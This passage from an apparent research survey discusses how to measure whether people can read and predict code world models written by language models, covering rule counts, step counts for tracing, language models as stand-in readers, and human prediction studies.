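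Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe their method, PoE-World, as learning hundreds of small programs. Their models for Montezuma's Revenge have more than 4,000 lines. The published examples have about ten lines each, so 4,000 lines would be roughly 400 programs. Tang and colleagues' method produced a single program of fewer than 100 lines for the same game, but it let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. On 1,000 random frames, it predicted the whole next observation correctly 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for PoE-World. A reader could probably learn to anticipate the shorter program's predictions, including the wrong ones, much faster.

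### Laws for a world with chance events

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weighted product for a version of Crafter, a survival game in which creatures move partly at random. Each rule, called a law, has a precondition and an effect, and only laws whose preconditions hold contribute to a prediction. For example, one law applies when the player acts on a stone tile while carrying any of three kinds of pickaxe. It adds one stone to the inventory and turns the tile into grass.

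Each law is easy to read, but some conflict. One law leaves skeletons where they are, while another lets each of their two coordinates stay the same or change by one. Both apply to every skeleton near the player, so the prediction depends on the laws' weights. The model also treats the two coordinates as independent, so the movement law allows four diagonal moves. A reader could easily miss this because the law's code has no explicit reference to diagonals.

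The weights add information to the laws. Khan and colleagues had their model pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, all but one of which broke a rule of the game. The model ranked the true state first 18.7 percent of the time with fitted weights and 13.0 percent without them, compared with 8.5 percent for random choice. In a prediction test for such a model, readers should therefore receive the weights along with the code. The researchers should also decide in advance whether readers have to give the most likely outcome or its probability.

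### A counting procedure

A rule count is useful only if a second person would arrive at roughly the same number. The following steps make that more likely.

1. Fix the unit. PoE-World allows one changed attribute per program, while a law in *One Life to Learn* may change several. The law for crafting a stone pickaxe uses up one wood and one stone and adds a pickaxe, so it is one rule by Khan and colleagues' unit and three by Piriyakulkij and colleagues'. If the model has weights, state the weight below which a rule no longer counts.
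2. Count the preconditions of each rule. The pickaxe law has three: the action, at least one wood and at least one stone. Alternatives joined by "or" also count, since a reader may have to check each of them. The mining law therefore has five. Report the average and the maximum.
3. Count the rules that apply together. Record which preconditions hold on each replayed transition and on each question in the prediction test. Replay alone would miss combinations that never came up in play. Report separately how many of the active rules set the same attribute, because those are the ones that can conflict.
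4. Count the exceptions, meaning the cases in which a specific rule overrides a more general one. Rules that apply to only one recorded transition deserve a separate count, because they may be patches that the language model added after a failed check.

The four rules give the following counts over the corridor's twelve possible transitions. The last column assumes a reader who knows the rule in that row and all the rules above it, and who otherwise expects nothing to change.

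| Rule | Preconditions | Transitions where it applies | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Wall | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Door | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Key | 1 | 3 | 12 |

At most two rules apply at once, and in half of the transitions only the move rule applies. There are three exceptions, two at the walls and one at the door. The key rule applies in three transitions but changes the state in only one, because in the other two the walker already has the key.

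The table version has twelve rules with three preconditions each (the cell, the key and the action), or 36 preconditions compared with four. No two of its rules apply together, it has no exceptions, and any question takes only one lookup. But a reader who has learned eight rows can answer eight questions and knows nothing about the other four. A reader who has learned the move rule can also answer eight, and has a good basis for guessing the rest. In a corridor of 50 cells, the move rule alone would correctly predict 98 of the 102 transitions. Description length also reflects this difference between a rule and a table, but a rule count shows how many predictions each rule accounts for.

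The table also doesn't show what depends on what. If someone moves the door from cell 3 to cell 4, only one number changes in the rule version. In the table version, one entry changes and two are added, because the walker can now reach cell 3 without the key. A reader couldn't tell from the table which entry to change, or that the ten entries for a walker with the key stay the same.

Rules are hardest to count in the arithmetic version. The person counting has to understand the program before they can find the four rules in its calculations, so the count partly measures that person's skill. Two people should count the rules in such programs independently and report how far they agree. The agents in Zeng and colleagues' *Schema* write transition rules in ordinary code and decide for themselves how to organise it, so their programs would probably also need two independent counts.

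### Rules that are easy alone and hard together

A program can have few rules and still be hard to predict if the result depends on their order. Suppose two programs have the same five rules, worded identically, but run the key rule and the wind in different orders. In both, the wind blows the walker one cell to the right after every move, unless the door is in the way. A walker in cell 2 without the key moves left into cell 1, and the wind carries it back to cell 2. If the key rule runs before the wind, the walker gets the key. If it runs after the wind, the walker is already back in cell 2 and never gets the key, however often it moves left.

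Researchers can test whether the order of two rules matters by swapping them and replaying the transitions to see whether any output changes. Five rules give ten pairs to test and 400 programs give 79,800, although most of those pairs combine programs that involve different objects or attributes and cannot affect each other directly. The number of pairs whose order matters is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the number of possible pairs.

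Some ways of combining rules require less of the reader. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists monotonicity as one factor that may affect interpretability. In a monotone combination, adding to one part of an explanation always pushes the result in the same direction. CASSANDRA's checks on actions combine this way. One failed check is enough to block an action, so a reader who finds one can stop reading. In a weighted product, another program can push the prediction either way, so the reader has to look at every active program before answering.

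Average accuracy can hide errors about how parts of a world depend on one another. Lymperopoulos and colleagues compared their full model of a simulated coffee shop with a version that predicted uncertain quantities, such as customer numbers and satisfaction, independently. The two versions predicted individual quantities about equally well, but agents that planned with the full model had an average budget of 9,951 after 50 days, while those that used the independent version averaged 4,853 and sometimes went bankrupt. Similarly, hard constraints in PoE-World raised the agent's success at Montezuma's Revenge from two of nine attempts to five of nine, but raised the accuracy of predicting the next observation only from 30 to 31 percent.

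These results come from only nine attempts by planning agents, but they suggest a risk for prediction tests. If every question asks about one attribute after one step, readers could score well without knowing which attributes change together. A test should also include questions about combinations, such as whether the shop can have many customers and low satisfaction on the same day.

### What research on rule-based classifiers adds

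People have studied the readability of rules mostly in classifiers, which assign a label to each case, such as a diagnosis to a patient. Even for classifiers, most research had gone into making predictions more accurate, according to *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Algorithms designed to produce comprehensible models usually minimised a count, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree or conditions in a rule set. User studies suggest that such counts alone are too simple to measure comprehensibility.

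*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) separates kinds of complexity that a single count would combine. It shows people decision sets, which are lists of if-then lines, and varies their size (the number of lines and the number of terms in each line's output), the number of new concepts (called cognitive chunks), and how often the same input conditions recur.

New concepts are the most relevant to code because a helper function introduces one. In an example from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an alien is "windy" if it is checking the news or coughing, and later lines can use that word instead of the two conditions. This shortens those lines, but the reader has to learn what "windy" means. The 2018 paper predicted that new concepts would slow people down, since they would have to consult more lines to reach a conclusion.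 The 2019 experiment also includes unnamed concepts, where the same combination of conditions recurs and readers have to notice the pattern themselves.

In the corridor program, a reader would gain little from learning the name `blocked()`, because the test for a blocked move occurs only once. If the corridor also contained a dog, a cart and a rolling ball, all stopped by the same obstacles, one definition would replace four copies of the test. A study of code world models should therefore report how many concepts a program defines and how often it uses each one. Both could change while the total number of rules stayed the same.

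Researchers generally expect a few long rules to be harder to understand than a larger number of short ones with the same total length, because the reader has to keep more conditions in mind at once. However, people do not always find shorter rules more plausible. In the conjunction fallacy, they judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. A rule that the door stops "a walker who has no key and comes from the left" may sound more convincing than one that leaves out the direction, even though it covers fewer cases. Plausibility ratings should therefore not replace a prediction test. The trials in which people read machine-learned logic programs, discussed in a later section, come closer to such a test.

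### From one classification to many steps

Predicting a single transition resembles classifying a case. The reader checks the preconditions, finds the rules that apply and works out the result. The number of preconditions, the number of new concepts and the length of each rule probably affect this task much as they affect classification. A world model adds two difficulties.

The reader of a world model has to know what stays the same. A classifier returns one label, but the state in Khan and colleagues' version of Crafter has more than 100 values, and most actions change only a few of them. In ordinary Python, a value keeps its old value unless a line changes it, so the program needs no rule for it. In PoE-World's product, an attribute that no active program sets is equally likely to take any value, so the model needs explicit rules for things that do not change. The model in the corridor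 example would need a rule that a walker who has the key keeps it, which raises the count from four to five even though the world is no more complicated.

The other difficulty is that each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. The plans Khan and colleagues simulated averaged about 18 steps. A reader who gets each step right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 18 right about 40 percent of the time. In practice the errors would not be independent, because someone who misunderstands a rule will repeat the mistake whenever the rule applies.

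In a game that Zeng and colleagues describe, each refuelling station works only once. An agent without step-by-step checks assumed it could reuse stations. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. The rule is short and has a single precondition, but applying it requires the reader to remember which stations the player has already visited.

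People may also be able to judge a plan without predicting every state. Khan and colleagues tested their model on three pairs of plans, such as mining stone straight away or making a pickaxe first. The model picked the better plan each time, although it overestimated the damage rate for fighting zombies unarmed as 1.67 instead of 1.0. A prediction test could include questions about which of two plans the program will rank higher, as well as what state it will return. Someone who knows that mining requires a pickaxe could choose the right plan and still lose track of how much wood is left.

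## Estimating tracing effort and using language models as stand-in readers

Line counts and rule counts can't predict bookkeeping errors, such as losing track of the wood halfway through a plan, because the amount of bookkeeping depends on the question as well as the program. Tracing effort is the number of steps a person must do by hand to get from one input to the program's output. A short program can take many steps to trace. For example, the three-term sequence function in Nguyen and colleagues' study takes about 24 additions for the input 14, even for someone who reuses the earlier terms.

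Counting steps requires no reader, but the other method in this section uses a stand-in reader, a language model that takes a person's place in a comprehension test. Researchers have had such models explain programs, predict their behaviour and rate their readability.

### Counting steps in the corridor

A step count, like a Halstead count, needs a rule for what to count. Here, each lookup, each arithmetic operation (including `min`, `max` and `|`) and each condition a reader has to test counts as one step. Copying a value doesn't count. Tests that Python skips don't count either, because a reader can skip them too.

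Suppose the walker is in cell 2 without the key and moves right. In the rule version, the reader looks up the move, adds it, checks that cell 3 is inside the corridor, checks that it is the door's cell, and checks for the key. The walker goes back to cell 2. To work out the function's second return value, the reader then checks for the key again and checks whether the walker is in cell 1. The rule version therefore takes seven steps for this transition. The arithmetic version takes eleven steps for every transition because it has no tests to skip.

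A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each output becomes the next input. The ten-step rollout in the table starts in the same state and takes one step right, one left, four right and four left. The walker bumps into the door, fetches the key, goes through the door to the far wall, bumps into it and walks back to cell 0.

| | Rule version | Table version | Arithmetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
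| Cell 2, no key, right | 7 | 1 lookup (2 rows) | 11 |
| Average over the twelve transitions | 5.25 | 1 lookup (6.5 rows) | 11 |
| Ten-step rollout | 54 | 10 lookups (71 rows) | 110 |

The arithmetic version is the shortest by every measure, but tracing it here takes about twice as many steps as tracing the rule version. The table version could rank first or second, depending on how many steps a lookup takes. A computer finds the right entry immediately, but a person reading from the top has to go through the rows shown in brackets, unless they notice how the rows are ordered and skip most of them. In a corridor of 50 cells, a person reading from the top would go through 51.5 rows on average, while the rule version would still need between four and seven steps.

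These counts apply to a reader who executes the program mechanically. A reader who understands the rule version knows that the door no longer matters once the walker has the key, and can work out the last eight moves of the rollout by counting cells. The step count is therefore closer to an upper limit on effort than to an estimate of it. It also varies from question to question, so a study should report the count for each question as well as the average for the program.

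### People who ran models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a count of this kind predicts how well people do. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is high enough. The data had two to five inputs and was artificial, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject.

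Participants first ran each model on a given input. They followed a diagram for the tree, and for the other two models they filled in a form covering every multiplication and sum. One of the inputs then changed slightly, and they gave the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blank form for redoing them. All answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

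| Model | Right on the first input (%) | Right on the changed input (%) | Right on both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1 | 77.3 | 63.9 |
| Logistic regression | 63.7 | 62.3 | 45.7 |
| Neural network | 59.8 | 53.7 | 36.2 |

These figures overstate how many people knew the answer, because some guessed correctly. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, about 54 percent knew it for the tree on the first input, 27 percent for the logistic regression and 20 percent for the neural network. Guessing alone could explain the neural network result on the changed input. Even with a form that spelled out the arithmetic, most people did not reliably reach the right answer for a model that multiplies and adds.

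Participants spent much less time on the changed input, so they probably did not run the whole model again. With the trees, this shortcut did not make them less accurate. A prediction test for a world model could include the same kind of question by telling readers what the program returns for one state and asking what would change if the walker had the key. Readers who can answer without retracing the program have learned something about its structure.

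Slack and colleagues counted operations by rewriting the models in plain Python and recording every arithmetic and logical operation during a prediction. Each branching point in a tree added three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the branch had ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. A path with five branching points took 17 operations, and one with ten took 32. These totals partly reflect how the software works, since a person looking at the diagram sees at a glance whether a branch has ended.

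People took longer as the number of operations rose. According to the paper's abstract, their accuracy also fell, but the results show this clearly only for decision trees, not for logistic regressions or neural networks. For those two models, the number of operations never varied with the input and covered a narrower range, and some participants may not have understood the task, which would hide any effect.

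Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations. This limit can't safely be applied to the ten-step rollout of the arithmetic version, which has 110 steps, because the two counts follow different rules. Also, only the neural networks in the study needed that many operations, so either the number of operations or the type of model could have caused the difficulty. The finding about time is safer to use. Some participants needed more than half an hour to run a neural network once, which is too long for an overseer with a queue of predictions to check.

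### Running time and file size as proxies

Timing a program is easier than counting its operations, which requires special software. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses running time as a proxy for the work of computing one output, and file size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading the whole program. These two kinds of work correspond to Lipton's two kinds of simulatability. The programs measured in the paper are policies, which take a state and return an action.

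They trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were decision trees, trees that test weighted sums of inputs, linear formulas and small neural networks. Before measuring the policies, they "unfolded" each one into plain Python that carries out its operations one after another. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill changes from a single call to `predict` into three formulas and two comparisons that pick the action with the highest result.

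Unfolding was essential. Without it, policies of the same kind had almost identical scores even when one had many times more parameters than another, because the machine learning library hid the difference. After unfolding, larger policies scored as harder to interpret. Unfolding would also expose the calculations behind the `einsum` call in Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors program. It would turn the corridor's table into a chain of comparisons, so finding the last row would take longer than finding the first.

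The evidence that these proxies track human readers is indirect. Kohler and colleagues did not test human readers, but compared their results with earlier user studies in which people found decision trees easier than models made of equations. The running-time results matched that conclusion. The file-size results did not always match, since some neural networks were smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues counted this as a success too, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. Since they accepted either order, their comparison can't show whether a proxy is good.

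They also compared the proxies with the time that software takes to prove facts about a neural network, such as that a policy never fires a lander's engine in a certain direction near the ground. Larger and slower networks took longer to verify. This shows that several computational measures of a network agree with one another, but it is little evidence of how easily people can understand the network.

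The effort an operation takes also differs between processors and people. Multiplying 30.83 by a speed with three decimals takes a processor about as long as comparing two numbers, while most people would need paper for the multiplication. A study could account for this by reporting multiplications, additions, comparisons and lookups separately. Loops cause another difficulty, which Kohler and colleagues acknowledge. Many world models contain loops that run once for every object on the screen, so the length of the unfolded program changes from one state to the next. Counting the steps for each test question, as in the corridor, avoids the need to choose one length.

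### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

None of these counts distinguishes a calculation that a reader can understand without working through every step from one that has to be done in full. A language model may be able to, since it can describe what a program does. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) builds a score called LINT on this idea, using GPT-4 throughout the following procedure.

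1. The first model receives a program and a description of its programming language. It explains the program at a high level, without going through it line by line and without programming jargon.
2. A second model checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first model has to write another one.
3. A third model receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and writes a program that should do the same thing. It makes five attempts.
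4. A script compares the behaviour of each attempt with that of the original on a scale from 0 to 1, and keeps the best result.

For a set of $n$ programs, the score is the average

$$\mathrm{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi} B(\pi, \pi')$$

where $\pi$ is an original program, $\pi'$ is the best reconstruction and $B$ is the similarity of their behaviour. (Kohler and colleagues describe the method as measuring perplexity, but it compares what the programs do.) The ban on line-by-line explanations is important, because otherwise the first model could dictate the code, and even a neural network would get a perfect score.

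Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on C programs for ten simple problems, such as sorting a list or calculating a square root. Each problem had an ordinary program and a deliberately obscure one that had won a contest for such code. The ordinary programs all scored 1.0 and the contest entries all scored 0.0. In the example they print, the obscure program is much shorter than the ordinary one, so a line count would have reversed LINT's plausible ranking.

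The other test used policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players collect resources and build armies. For 20 policies written by a search algorithm, the reconstructions chose the same action as the originals about 94 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 86.6 percent after the researchers added ten lines of useless code to each policy, and to 73.2 percent with 23 such lines. For ten policies written by people, agreement fell from 98 to 92 and then 85 percent. Counting lines would have ranked all these versions in the same order, so the result does not show that using language models is worth the extra effort.

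The scale also needs a lower reference point. A different policy picked at random from the same 20 agreed with the original on 73.3 percent of actions, because so many actions in the game are workers collecting resources. The reconstructions of the most obscured policies scored 73.2 percent, so they were no better than a random choice. A lower reference point would matter even more for world models, because most of the state usually stays the same and a program that predicts no change can get most values right.

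One of the published examples shows that a model can reconstruct a policy from another model's explanation more accurately than a person would. The original policy tells units to attack enemies in range, but the explanation says that units unable to train a worker remain idle. The second model still put the attack instruction back in the right place, perhaps by drawing on the description of the programming language, which both models had. A person reading the same explanation would expect the units to do nothing.

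Adapting LINT to a code world model only requires changing the comparison of behaviour to the share of state and action combinations for which the original and reconstructed programs return the same next state. The score depends heavily on which states are included. If the first model describes the arithmetic version as a corridor with a locked door, the reconstruction will probably behave like the rule version. It would then score 1.0 on the transitions that can occur in play, but 0.95 on all 20 combinations of state and action, because the two programs disagree about the walk through the locked door.

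LINT is well suited to studying readability in one respect: the model that rebuilds the program works from an explanation and never sees the original. This puts it in roughly the position of a person who has read the code and kept only an idea of how it works. A researcher could ask this model to predict outputs from the explanation instead of writing a new program. That would be closer to a prediction test and would remove the need to judge how similar two programs are.

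### Predicting behaviour with and without an explanation

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, measured how well GPT-4 could predict two small language models' answers to unusual yes-or-no questions about topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the small model's answers. In some conditions it also received an explanation of each answer, such as a list of the words that had influenced the small model most. It then estimated the probability that the small model would say yes.

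The new questions contained phrases that had not appeared in the examples, which made it harder to succeed by copying the nearest one. The researchers measured the distance between the estimated and actual probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Without explanations, the average distance was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped, with averages ranging from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

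A failure like this could mean that the explanations were useless or that GPT-4 could not use them. Mills and colleagues tested the second possibility by replacing the small language models with a simple formula whose workings they knew. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered, and to 0.16 with the formula's actual weights. GPT-4 could therefore apply a good explanation to new cases.

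This design suits code world models. The program replaces the explanation, and the stand-in predicts the same held-out transitions twice, once from a few recorded transitions and once from those transitions plus the program. The difference between the two scores measures how much the program helps. Without the first condition, a high score might only mean that the game is easy to guess. Since the program determines the model's output exactly, it should help about as much as the weights did, if the stand-in can follow it.

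*ALMANACS* also includes a rare comparison with people. Ten human labellers, each working for 40 hours, made predictions for 375 of the questions under the same conditions. Like GPT-4, they did no better overall with any kind of explanation than with none, within the margin of error. On hiring decisions, however, two kinds of explanation helped the labellers but not GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than the labellers on almost every topic.

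The last result limits what a stand-in can measure. A model that already predicts well without an explanation has little room to improve, so its scores may not reflect the value of an explanation that people need. Two world-model programs that help a stand-in equally might still differ greatly in how much they help human readers.

### Rating how readable code looks

The easiest way to use a stand-in is to ask it for a score. In *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten language models rate 656 pieces of Java, Python and CUDA code (CUDA is used to program graphics processors). They compared the scores with ratings that people had given in three earlier studies. The raters were computer science students in two of those studies and more than 5,000 developers in the third, which includes all of the Python and CUDA code.

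Model and human ratings agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA. Even for Java, one set of ratings accounts for only about six percent of the variation in the other. An older statistical model based on features such as line length and vocabulary did slightly better on Java, with a correlation of 0.31. Some of the disagreement probably comes from inconsistent human ratings, since Ouédraogo and colleagues cite research in which 20 to 30 percent of developers' readability judgements contradicted their own earlier ones. That inconsistency cannot explain why agreement was higher for Java than for the other two languages.

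The models also rated more of the pieces readable than the human raters did, 65 percent compared with 44 percent. For CUDA, the figures were 49 and 16 percent. Larger models came closer to the human scores. Telling a model to answer as a student or as a senior engineer made almost no difference.

Giving the models criteria that developers care about, such as nesting and a clear purpose, changed their explanations more than it improved their scores. For ordinary Java code, the share of explanations that mentioned nesting rose from 12 to 85 percent, but the scores moved slightly further from the human ratings. The criteria brought the scores closer to the human ratings only for Java test code. A model's reasons for a score can therefore sound much more like a developer's without the score becoming more accurate.

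The models in this study, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may agree better with people, but that would not settle what the ratings measure. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it appears coherent and understandable to people) from its utility (whether it helps them achieve a goal). Readability ratings are about plausibility, while a prediction test measures utility for one goal.

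Comments and naming together made up almost half of the features mentioned in the models' explanations, while complexity made up about a tenth. Better names and a comment about the door would probably raise the arithmetic version's rating considerably, but the reader would still have to carry out eleven steps for each prediction. The human ratings in these studies might well go up too, so even perfect agreement between models and people would not make a rating a good substitute for a prediction test.

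### Where a stand-in and a person part ways

A stand-in that predicts outputs avoids the trouble with ratings, but it may succeed where people would fail. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, asked eleven language models for the final values of all variables in programs written in a small version of C. People wrote some of the programs, a language model produced others by translating contest solutions, and a random generator produced the rest. The researchers supplied the rules of the language with each program. In some versions they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a plus sign meant subtraction and "less than" meant "greater than".

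| | Written by people | Translated by a model | Randomly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code | 19 | 106 | 794 |
| Median cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| Median number of steps executed | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| GPT-5-mini, usual meanings (% correct) | 100 | 95 | 55 |
| GPT-5-mini, swapped meanings (% correct) | 79 | 65 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, usual meanings (% correct) | 99 | 94 | 69 |
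| Gemini 2.5 Pro, swapped meanings (% correct) | 98 | 87 | 39 |

With the usual meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 69 percent of the randomly generated programs, half of which have at least 794 lines. Few people would attempt one by hand. A stand-in with this ability would answer nearly every question about the corridor programs correctly, whichever version it received, so its scores could not rank the versions. Newer models can probably trace even longer programs, and the range of programs hard enough to produce different scores will keep shrinking.

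In the table, the translated and the randomly generated programs execute about the same number of steps, yet both models did far worse on the generated ones. The models had to find the relevant steps in much more text, which may explain the difference, but the generated programs are also stranger in other ways. People may have the same difficulty. If so, a step count would underestimate the effort of reading a long program with many branches that never run.

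Swapping the symbols shows how much a model relies on what code normally means. On the short programs written by people, the open model QwQ 32B fell from 98 to 7 percent correct when familiar symbols changed their meaning. With symbols from an obscure ancient script, which have no usual meaning in code, it still got 86 percent right. It could therefore follow unfamiliar rules, but it usually failed when they contradicted familiar ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly fell on these programs but dropped 30 points on the generated ones.

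The same mistake is easy to make with world-model programs, because many describe games that a language model knows. A stand-in that recognises Pong may predict where the ball goes from its knowledge of Pong. It will then score well on a correct program however obscure the code is, and it will miss the places where the program gets the game wrong. People may also rely on expectation, for instance when asked where the walker in the arithmetic version ends up after moving left from cell 4 without the key. A model will answer "cell 2" if it traces every line and "cell 4" if it relies on expectation, but neither answer shows how many people would get it right.

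Researchers can check for these problems before they trust a stand-in's scores. They can first withhold all tools, because a model that can execute the program can get its answers from the Python interpreter instead of by reading the code. They can then run the stand-in without the program to measure how many transitions it can guess from the names of the states and actions alone. If it gets 90 percent right, only the remaining 10 percent can provide evidence about the code's readability.

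Researchers can also change a rule in a familiar game, for example so that the key locks the door, and change the program to match. The code stays about as long and as branched, and the step count barely changes, so a stand-in whose accuracy drops sharply was relying on the usual rule. Researchers can also give both programs to a few people, whose accuracy may drop just as much. If it does, a stand-in whose accuracy holds steady is a less realistic reader.

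A weaker model makes more mistakes, so it can distinguish between more programs, but its mistakes may have causes that don't affect people, such as losing count in a long list. Running several models of different strength on the same questions shows whether the programs' ranking depends on the model. A study should publish each model's name, version and reasoning effort. It should also publish the answers to individual questions, because two readers can both score 80 percent but fail on entirely different transitions.

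## Testing whether people can predict what the program will do

To test whether a stand-in reader resembles human readers, people must answer the same questions. Nobody seems to have done this for code world models. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study in which people read a world model written by a language model and then predicted its output, though a thesis or workshop paper published elsewhere may contain one.

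Researchers have used this kind of test on ordinary code for years. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reuses data from several experiments, including one in which 208 people gave 2,067 answers about the output of JavaScript programs. In another, 121 people gave 12,100 ratings of how readable Java code looked. On average, each person gave about ten predictions in the first experiment and 100 ratings in the second, so ratings may be popular partly because they take less effort to collect.

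### The closest study so far

The closest study to the missing one is an experiment with beginners. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. Each student did five exercises, such as reversing every word in a list and then sorting the list. For each exercise, students first read a description with one example and typed the output they expected for three inputs. They then saw a Python function that Code Llama, an open model from Meta, had written for the exercise, and typed what the function would return for the same inputs. The code stayed on the screen, and students could type ERROR if they thought it would crash. Half of the functions were wrong, and the researchers reminded students that the code might contain bugs.

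Students predicted all three outputs correctly for 95 of the 160 descriptions, but for only 52 of the 160 functions (32.5 percent). This scoring is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole exercise. For the functions, students could have predicted anywhere from 32.5 to 77.5 percent of the individual outputs correctly, depending on how many they got wrong in each failed exercise.

The kind of mistake matters more to an overseer than the number of mistakes. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the same answer for the function as for the description at least once, although the function returned something else. Only three said afterwards that they had assumed the code would work as described. Students did much better on correct functions, but part of that success involved no reading of code, because copying the answer from the description also gives the right answer when the function is correct.

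Zi and colleagues found no reliable effect of comments, loops, list comprehensions or recursion. With only 160 exercises, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

This study tested prediction on code from a language model, so it differs from the missing study mainly in its material and its readers. The two functions printed in the paper have five source lines each and keep no state between calls, whereas a world model's output becomes its next input. An overseer would probably know more Python than the students, 18 of whom met features they had never learned. But an overseer also starts with an idea of how the game should work, much like the students, who all read a description of the exercise first. The study therefore can't show how the students would have done without the description.

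### Machine-learned rules that people have read

In a related line of research, participants read logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules and which a computer can learn from examples. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, modelled their test on school reading comprehension tests. In their printed example, the relation `p1` holds between a parent and their child, and `p` holds between two people if `p1` links the first to a third person and that person to the second. John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and the question is whether `p` holds between John and Harry. It does, because `p` means "grandparent", although the program doesn't use that word.

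In their first experiment, people's comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained anonymous names such as `p1`. In the second, people could not work out a relation from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the definition the machine had learned. This is good evidence that people can learn things from a machine-written program that they could not learn from the data alone.

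The evidence on names is less clear. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, reports the earlier trials on which this work builds. According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people in those trials answered questions about a family tree, and meaningful names did not consistently make them faster. Encouraging people to think of names for the intermediate concepts did not measurably help either. Names could still affect accuracy without affecting speed.

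These participants read the program itself, which is rare in studies of explanations. But a family tree doesn't change in response to actions, and the question about John and Harry has only two possible answers. A reader of a world model has to predict a complete new state, often several times in a row.

### Choosing readers

The readers should resemble the people who are supposed to be able to read the program. If the claim concerns safety reviewers, students who have taken one programming course are the wrong group. Readers also need to know the language features the program uses, or the test will measure their knowledge of Python. A short test on unrelated code can check this before anyone sees the world model. For the corridor, this short test would cover dictionary lookups for the table version and `min` and `max` for the arithmetic version.

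Each reader should see only one version of the corridor program. All three versions produce the same outputs in play, so someone who has read the rule version already knows what the table version will return. A study that compares versions within one person would need a different game for each version.

Researchers often drop some participants or summarise the rest selectively, which can change the result. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested 517 people recruited online, with 20 attempts at each problem. They found that effort varied a great deal, so their "human" score is the 80th percentile for each problem. On a problem scored as right or wrong, that score is perfect if as few as five of the 20 people succeed. One type of question had six answer options, so if everyone had guessed, the human score would still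 have been perfect on about 23 percent of such problems.

That score may be a fair benchmark for AI systems, but it would make almost any program look readable. A study of readability should report the median reader's score and the spread of scores, and set its rules for excluding people before collecting answers.

### Groups that do not see the program

People already know how corridors, keys and doors work, so they can predict some transitions without reading the program. Suppose a comparison group learns only that the corridor has five cells, that the walker may hold a key, and that the possible actions are left and right. They get ten of the twelve possible transitions right by assuming that the walker moves one cell and stops at the ends. Someone who reads the program but misses the door gets eleven. That reader's score of 92 percent is only one answer better than the comparison group's,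 so the score alone doesn't show that the program is readable.

Both groups need the same description of the states and actions. If only the readers hear that cell 3 contains a door, the difference between the groups will partly measure the effect of that hint.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

$$E = C_{\mathrm{ex}} - C$$

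where $C_{\mathrm{ex}}$ is people's average accuracy on new cases after they have studied the explanation, and $C$ is their accuracy without it. The same difference can measure what people gain from reading a program. It can be negative, in which case the explanation did harm.

For their experiments, they turned a learned logic program for winning at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) into explanations in text and pictures. In three trials with the ordinary game, the explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers thought this was partly because adults already knew the game too well to improve. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources with the same underlying structure. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. Half of them saw explanations during training.

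The researchers recruited 90 people online but limited the main analysis to the 58 whose first scores were close to the average. People who had seen explanations did better than the others when a win took two moves (p = 0.028). When a win took three moves, their performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005). The explanations made no measurable difference for immediate wins.

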